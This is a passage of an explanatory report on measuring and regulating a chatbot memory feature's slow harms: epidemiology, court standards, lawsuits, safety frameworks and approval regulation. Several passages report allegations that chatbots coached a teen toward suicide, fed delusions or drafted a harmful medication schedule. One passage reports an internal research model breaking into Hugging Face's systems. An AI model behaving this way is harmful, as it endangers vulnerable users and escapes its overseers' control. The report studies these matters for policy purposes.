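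AI has no equivalent of insurance claims, which record both treatments and diagnoses. The chatbot company has records of who used its memory feature and hospitals have records of who had a crisis, but nobody has both. Joining them requires users' consent, a trusted organisation to match the names, and strong protection for sensitive data. If a company asks for consent only after a scandal, the users who agree will probably not be representative.

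With joined records, a case-control study can need far fewer people than a randomised trial. Researchers start with people who have had a crisis, find similar people who have not, and compare how many in each group had used memory for more than six months. If half of all comparable users had done so, about 1,900 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting Harm B, compared with 431,000 per group in a randomised trial. The required number rises steeply if nearly everyone has memory, because there are then very few people without it to compare.

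The smaller study is also much more easily biased. If lonely people have crises three times as often as others, and make up 40% of memory users but only 25% of everyone else, memory would appear to raise the risk by a fifth even if it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measured it before people chose whether to use memory. But they can't adjust for differences nobody recorded, so an effect as small as Harm B's isn't convincing on its own if it comes from a study without random assignment.

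### The Bradford Hill considerations

Epidemiologists often have to judge whether one thing causes another without a randomised trial. In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things to consider, and researchers still use them. The table applies them to memory and Harm B.

| Consideration | What would support the claim that memory causes crises |
|---|---|
| Strength | A large increase in risk, which Harm B lacks |
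| Consistency | Similar results from other companies, countries and methods |
| Specificity | An effect on one distinctive illness, which Harm B also lacks |
| Timing | Use of memory before the first symptoms |
| Dose-response | More crises among people with longer or heavier use |
| Plausibility | A believable mechanism, such as repeated support for a false belief |
| Coherence | No conflict with other facts, such as trends in hospital admissions |
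| Experiment | Fewer crises in a group without memory, or after its removal |
| Analogy | Similar harm from another product that remembers personal troubles |

Hill did not intend this as a scoring system, and the only logical requirement is that the cause come before the harm. Even that order can be hard to establish, because a developing illness may lead someone to confide in a chatbot months before a doctor recognises the symptoms. A dose-response pattern is also weak evidence here, because people who are becoming ill may use the chatbot more.

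The strength of an association was important evidence in Hill's own field, where smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. It is hard to imagine a hidden difference between people that could produce so large a gap, but easy to imagine one that could produce an increase of a fifth. The best evidence on Harm B would therefore come from experiments, and AI companies are better placed than tobacco researchers to run them because they can assign a feature at random.

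### Proof for a population and for one person

Even a perfect study of Harm B would leave each affected family without an answer. Let RR be the relative risk, the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. For every case that would have happened anyway, exposed people have RR cases in total, so RR − 1 of them are extra. The share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused is

attributable share = (RR − 1)/RR

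In most American civil cases, the person suing has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50%. The share of cases attributable to the product passes 50% when the relative risk (RR) passes 2. Schachtman Law, a blog on scientific evidence in court, quotes a 1994 reference manual for federal judges that drew the line at this doubling. Courts have often, but not always, followed it. In a case about breast implants, one court dismissed a relative risk of 1.24 as too close to 1 to be worth serious consideration, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*.

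| Example | Relative risk | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| Harm B, all long-term users | 1.2 | 17% |
| Breast implant case | 1.24 | 19% |
| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the 2005 rofecoxib trial | 1.9 | 48% |
| A doubling of risk | 2 | 50% |
| Harm B, if it all falls on a vulnerable 5% | 5 | 80% |

With Harm B, long-term users have 120,000 crises a year, and memory causes 20,000 of them. If the only evidence is statistical, each of the 120,000 people can show just a 17% chance that memory caused their crisis, so all of them lose and the company pays nothing for 20,000 injuries. The rule can be just as unfair to a company. At a relative risk of 2.1, every claimant would pass the test, including the ten in 21 whose illness had another cause.

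A court could instead award every claimant 17% of their losses, which would charge the company roughly the right total. But this would pay too little to the claimants whom memory had injured and compensate many others for losses that memory did not cause.

The last row of the table shows why it is useful to identify vulnerable users. If researchers could show in advance who was at risk, those who became ill would have a strong case that memory was the cause, and others would know that memory was unlikely to explain their illness. Evidence about an individual can also raise or lower the probability. For example, it rises if doctors rule out the other common causes. The formula counts only extra cases, so if memory also brings forward crises that would have happened later, the formula understates how many people it harms.

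### Which company made the pill

Daughters who developed a rare cancer after their mothers took diethylstilbestrol could clearly link the cancer to the drug, but decades later few could find out which of about 200 companies had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed such plaintiffs to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company was to pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

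This approach, called market-share liability, solves the problem of an unknown manufacturer. It would not help victims of Harm B, who know which chatbot they used but can't show that it caused their crisis. If someone had confided in four chatbots, a court would have less reason to treat the makers alike than it had with diethylstilbestrol, because the pills were interchangeable, while chatbots differ in their models, safeguards and memory.

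### The chatbot lawsuits

Plaintiffs in recent chatbot cases usually have a record of what the product did, which the daughters lacked. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that the app was a product insofar as her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. This matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

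Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court had decided what caused Setzer's death. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death in 2025. Their claims include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). OpenAI denies that its products were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). Both sides rely on his conversations with ChatGPT. The family claims that it acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI's defence, as described in a passage quoted by AEI, an American think tank, is that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines, relatives and other help more than 100 times. The logs can show what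 ChatGPT wrote, but the two sides still disagree about what effect it had.

In February 2026, the California court combined Raine's case with 11 others for joint handling, over his father's objection. The petition for coordination bears directly on the invented memory feature, because the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through several features, including a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". They blame the features in combination, so even if they win, the result may not show what effect memory had on its own.

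Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues, in which case the stricter rules for defective products would not apply. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, one of the newer plaintiffs, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in Lebanon, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. No family in a drug case could describe the exposure in such detail, but a word count doesn't establish what the boy would have done without those words.

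Other cases test how far responsibility extends:

- *A killing.* The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that months of conversations strengthened her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself in August 2025. A federal judge has let a related case proceed alongside the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.
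- *A mass shooting.* OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- *Medical advice.* The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

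The epilepsy case most resembles Harm A. If the log contains the schedule and medical records show that she followed it, a doctor can explain how it led to the harm without studying other users. The cause is harder to trace in the delusion and dependency cases, because the alleged harm built up over many conversations and the person's earlier troubles must also be considered.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular person's illness, so evidence about a whole population could be more useful to it than to a family.

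If the company has kept the old model, an expert witness could also replay a user's messages with memory switched off and see whether the replies change. This test can't account for what the user might have written differently after the first changed reply. For someone harmed by Harm B, it might show only that a year of acceptable replies would have been slightly different and still acceptable.

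## Who decides, and by what standard

Courts usually judge a product after it has hurt someone. Before release, a company or government has to decide using evidence that is rarely conclusive. It can mistakenly release something harmful or withhold something useful, and the rules it follows affect how often it makes each mistake.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the company with the hypothetical memory feature does not know whether long-term use causes two extra crises a year per 10,000 users, as in Harm B, or prevents two. Either effect begins after six months. The table shows how four choices would change the number of crises over three years, compared with never releasing the feature. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that a study always gives the right answer.

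| Choice | If memory harms users | If the harm is permanent | If memory helps users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone without a study | 50,000 more | 50,000 more | 50,000 fewer |
| Release to everyone except a holdout group | 4,000 more | 50,000 more | 50,000 fewer |
| Give memory to a million users for a year, then decide | 100 more | 500 more | 30,000 fewer |
| Never release | No change | No change | No change |

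The third column applies if people who have used memory for six months keep the higher risk even after the company switches it off.

If memory is equally likely to harm or help, releasing it without a study has an average effect of zero. Releasing it with a holdout group prevents about 23,000 crises on average, because the company can keep memory if it helps and withdraw it early if it harms. The one-year trial prevents only about 15,000 on average because, if memory helps, everyone outside the trial waits a year for it.

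If the harm is permanent, the trial becomes the better choice. The holdout group reveals the harm too late, and its average benefit falls to about zero, while the trial still prevents about 15,000 crises. The trial is better when the chance of permanent harm exceeds about 29%, compared with about 84% for harm that stops on withdrawal. A company that plans to publish a model's weights faces a similar calculation because it cannot withdraw them afterward.

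Waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to collect evidence. The table also gives equal weight to a crisis that memory causes and one that it fails to prevent. Many people would consider the first worse, especially if the users who suffer are not the ones who benefit.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. After the one-year trial, with a million users on memory and a million without it, one rule would let the company release memory unless the trial showed harm. A feature with Harm B would have about a 15% chance of being released, and a harmless feature would have a 2.5% chance of being blocked. Another rule would require the company to show that any increase in crises is below 20%, much as Merck had to show that its vaccine did not multiply a risk by ten. That would lower the chance of releasing a feature with Harm B to 2.5%, but raise the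 chance of blocking a harmless one to about 18%.

A four-week test provides no information about Harm B, so the outcome would depend only on the choice of rule. Every memory feature would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

Companies and regulators also fear different outcomes. A company loses money while it waits. A regulator that approves a harmful product can expect angry victims and a public inquiry, but it is less likely to be blamed for delaying a useful one, because hardly anyone can tell that the product would have helped them.

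### How developers decide

Many large developers use capability thresholds, which require a company to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company does not release a model in the "High" class until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model in the "Critical" class, such as Astra, also needs safeguards during development.

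In practice, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible rule for inconclusive tests, but it applies only to the dangers that the company has listed. Remembering a user's troubles is not a dangerous ability in itself, so a feature that does this could cause Harm B without crossing any threshold.

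The nearest category in OpenAI's governance framework is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of human behaviour, as in election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and has not set graded levels for it, as it has for cyberattacks and biological weapons. NVIDIA and Cohere look beyond catastrophes in their policies and emphasise risks specific to a field of use, which could include slower harms.

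A safety case is a more demanding standard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three arguments that developers typically make:

- *Inability.* The model cannot do the dangerous thing.
- *Control.* Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it.
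- *Alignment.* The model is unlikely to attempt it.

A control argument could work for Harm A. The company would claim that fewer than one conversation in 26 million ends in a dangerous reply, and support this with test results, the grader's error rate and evidence that the test resembled real use. For Harm B, an inability argument fails because the chatbot can clearly write sympathetic replies. A control argument fails because a filter has no forbidden content to block, and a trustworthiness argument fails because the model can cause the harm without trying to. The safety case would need a long-term comparison of people who use the chatbot with its memory feature and people who use it without.

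OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Safety cases can be more rigorous for aircraft and nuclear plants than for AI, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

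Under its November 2026 document, OpenAI reviews a model each time before widening access to it. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it before it leaves the isolated research environment. Some of these tests replay records of employees' coding work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and reviews the alarms that monitoring raised while staff used the model. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can halt training or hold back the release.

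These gates improve on a single check at launch, and reviewing alarms from internal use can reveal faults that a prepared test would miss. But the tests that 日本時事新聞 describes examine the model, its safeguards and its logs, and none of them follows users for months. The internal Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage, which leaves the company considerable freedom.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that their competitors already use.

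Two of the weak points matter particularly for slow harms. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and Harm B is unknown when the company releases memory. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without that figure, an outsider cannot check whether a company kept or lowered its standard. Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors', so they could all become less careful together without any breaking its own rule.

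The scores describe what companies wrote, and a company may act better or worse than its document. Some of the documents have since changed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A company that can revise its own standard can respond quickly to a new danger, but it can also relax the standard when safety becomes expensive.

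### What the law requires

The European and state laws on frontier models require a company to describe its own process, supply evidence and report certain incidents, but they do not require it to ask permission before release.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Before or at release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force for these models since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report on the model to the EU's AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
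| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Report within 72 hours |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. The duties themselves are binding, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

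The code requires companies to assess the same four dangers that appear in OpenAI's governance framework and to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health. It is the only one of the three regimes that gives a company a clear reason to consider Harm B before release. The company could still argue that memory is a feature of its product rather than an ability of the underlying model, or that an increase of two crises per 10,000 users is too small to count as systemic.

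SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law defines catastrophic risk as the possibility that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm A and Harm B fall outside this definition because each hurts one person at a time.

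*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but people may be hurt while lawmakers wait for better evidence. The law tries to produce that evidence by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. This approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It depends on those checks, and the paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

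SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, so the rule works best if the state also sets a minimum for what companies must promise. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature originally passed a stricter bill that barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

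The EU and California differ more in their reporting duties than in their duties before release. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. If a dangerous reply from the invented chatbot injured a European user, the company would have to report it. California would not require a report, because a single injury of this kind is not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53.

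Harm B would produce few reports anywhere. Each crisis seriously harms someone's mental health, but the EU requires a report only if the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The company usually wouldn't know about the crisis at all, and the chance that its model was involved in any one case is 17%. It could therefore obey the rule fully and never report the 20,000 extra crises.

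Other laws deal with emotional harm more directly. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. New York also has a law on companion chatbots and suicidal thoughts. These rules could prevent some crises, whatever caused them, but they do not require anyone to measure whether long-term users fare worse.

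### The US interventions of 2026

In May 2026, the Trump administration considered vetting AI models before release, which some public discussion compared to the FDA's review of drugs. A draft order gave the government 90 days with the most capable models. President Trump was due to sign a broad version on May 21 but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

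PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order President Trump signed on June 2 cut the period for government access to 30 days. The process is voluntary. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order forbids using it to create a mandatory licence.

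Critics faulted the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it contained the parts of a workable system but should have made them compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and people can comment on it and challenge it in court. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warned that taking part might become nearly mandatory, since a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

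On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The move showed how much power the government had even without a licensing law. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes it as a directive to halt foreign use and sees it as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable regulatory system. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

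*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Without seeing the standard, companies cannot plan their tests around it and researchers cannot judge whether it is any good. The FDA, by contrast, publishes guidance on what evidence it expects.

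Thirty days is long enough to learn a good deal about Harm A. In that time, an agency could run 30 million simulated conversations by averaging about 12 a second, and would have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. To show that the chatbot met the stricter rate of one in 26 million, the agency would need 78 million clean conversations. That would take 78 days at the same pace, so the 90 days in the draft would have been enough. But more computing can replace more time for this type of harm, so the agency could also finish in 30 days by running 30 conversations a second.

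The agency would learn nothing about Harm B from a 30-day or 90-day review, because both end before the six-month mark, so the argument over the review's length made no difference to harms of this kind. The order would not lead officials to look for either harm, because its tests concern cyber abilities. A month of expert attacks can reveal a lot about those abilities.

### The case for approval

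*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The paper emphasises that the testing and the veto strengthen each other. A firm has a reason to run the tests properly because it cannot sell the product without them. The regulator also usually demands more evidence than the firm would gather on its own, so the firm tests more. A drug company with other products in development has a further reason to behave well, because it will soon need the same regulator's approval again.

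Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed FDA-style approval for AI on a podcast in October 2026. He said a company cannot simply invent a drug and sell it, but has to convince the FDA through work that costs around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least such a requirement, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He guessed the world might have only a year or two before the situation became much worse. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) explains that he heard the idea discussed at a closed briefing for US senators, and that it would mainly move the burden of proof from society to the developer.

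In *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to prove safety at several approval points, and that regulators should have access to the models and continue to monitor them after release. In October 2026, Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). In their letter, they also asked for companies to make AI security breaches public.

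The strongest reason to require outside approval is that a company now judges its own evidence while it stands to profit from the release. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, which shows that a company can act against its immediate interest. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to do so, and a less careful competitor could have released a similar model.

### Where approval fits badly

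A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Carpenter and Ezell consider an AI product much harder to define. A developer can retrain a model, a customer can adapt it, and someone else can connect it to new tools, and any of these changes may alter the risk. Requiring approval for every change could make routine updates take months, but if no changes required it, the approved version would soon be out of use.

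Some regulators already deal with changing products. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices describe certain future changes in advance, along with the tests they will run, so that they don't need a new application for each one. A regulator could similarly approve a chatbot's persistent memory, let the company replace the underlying model without a new review, and require one if the chatbot began to use years of messages instead of weeks. This would solve only part of the problem, because updates that look minor sometimes change behaviour in important ways, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

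Measuring the risk is a second difficulty. Drug regulators know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate how likely they are. With AI, experts may identify a danger without knowing how likely it is, and may not think of other dangers at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a fall in house prices severe enough to cause the crisis.

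This objection is convincing for novel catastrophes but weaker for Harm A and Harm B, because a company can count dangerous replies and compare crises in two randomly chosen groups. Drug regulators did not start with good methods either. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental design. An approval requirement could similarly create demand for better AI tests. Until those tests exist, the regulator would have to approve or block some products on little more than judgement.

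A regulator also has to see what companies are doing. In the United States, a company must register a drug before testing it on people, and hospitals and independent scientists take part in the trials. Bank regulators receive hundreds or thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers share much less. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that rent out computing power could detect large training runs, but this would not reveal a small company adapting an existing model or give the regulator the expertise to interpret a developer's tests.

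Approval at launch may also come too late, because a model can do harm before its release, whereas a rejected drug left on a shelf harms nobody. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible for breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A regulator that reviewed only public launches would not have examined it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for only the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and another before deployment. It identifies five difficulties: preventing companies from releasing models without permission, getting regulators to specify what counts as ready, making experiments reliable, letting safe models skip the process, and keeping the administrative burden low. The first approval is especially hard to design because the regulator must judge a model that does not exist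 yet.

### Delay, incumbents and alternatives

Critics of delay have a strong case when a product is useful and its harms are easy to reverse. In the decision table, waiting a year for a helpful memory feature leaves 20,000 crises unprevented. But a regulator has options between full approval and a ban. It could let a million people use memory during a study, approve low-risk features immediately, or allow a general release on condition that the company keeps a holdout group. The delay would then be longest where the harm might be permanent, which is where waiting is most valuable.

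Approval could also protect large companies from competition. If the evidence for each model cost a billion dollars, as Hinton's comparison implies, OpenAI and Google could pay, but a new company probably could not. Regulators can reduce this advantage, though not remove it completely, by exempting small projects, as *Certified Safe* proposes, or by paying for shared tests. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that the concentration critics fear would make approval work better, because a regulator can watch a few firms more easily than many.

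Some libertarian writers would rely instead on self-regulation and lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell respond that drug companies need approval and can also be sued, so a government can use both. Lawsuits could work for Harm A but would do little about Harm B, because its victims could rarely prove the cause.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an FDA for AI, but recommend that governments first experiment with other rules and better tests, then use what they learn to decide whether approval would work. Several parts of drug regulation could be useful even without a general veto. A government could set the tests for a known danger, require companies to give outsiders access to the results, and order a company to withdraw a product under published rules that let it appeal.

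For Harm B, the most useful condition would be a holdout group of a million people from the day of launch. It would cost the company little, would not delay the feature for the other 99 million users, and would probably detect the harm within about eight months. The regulator would have to make sure the company finished the study, since drug companies have often been slow to finish theirs. The company would have a much stronger reason to finish if its approval expired after a year unless it delivered the results.
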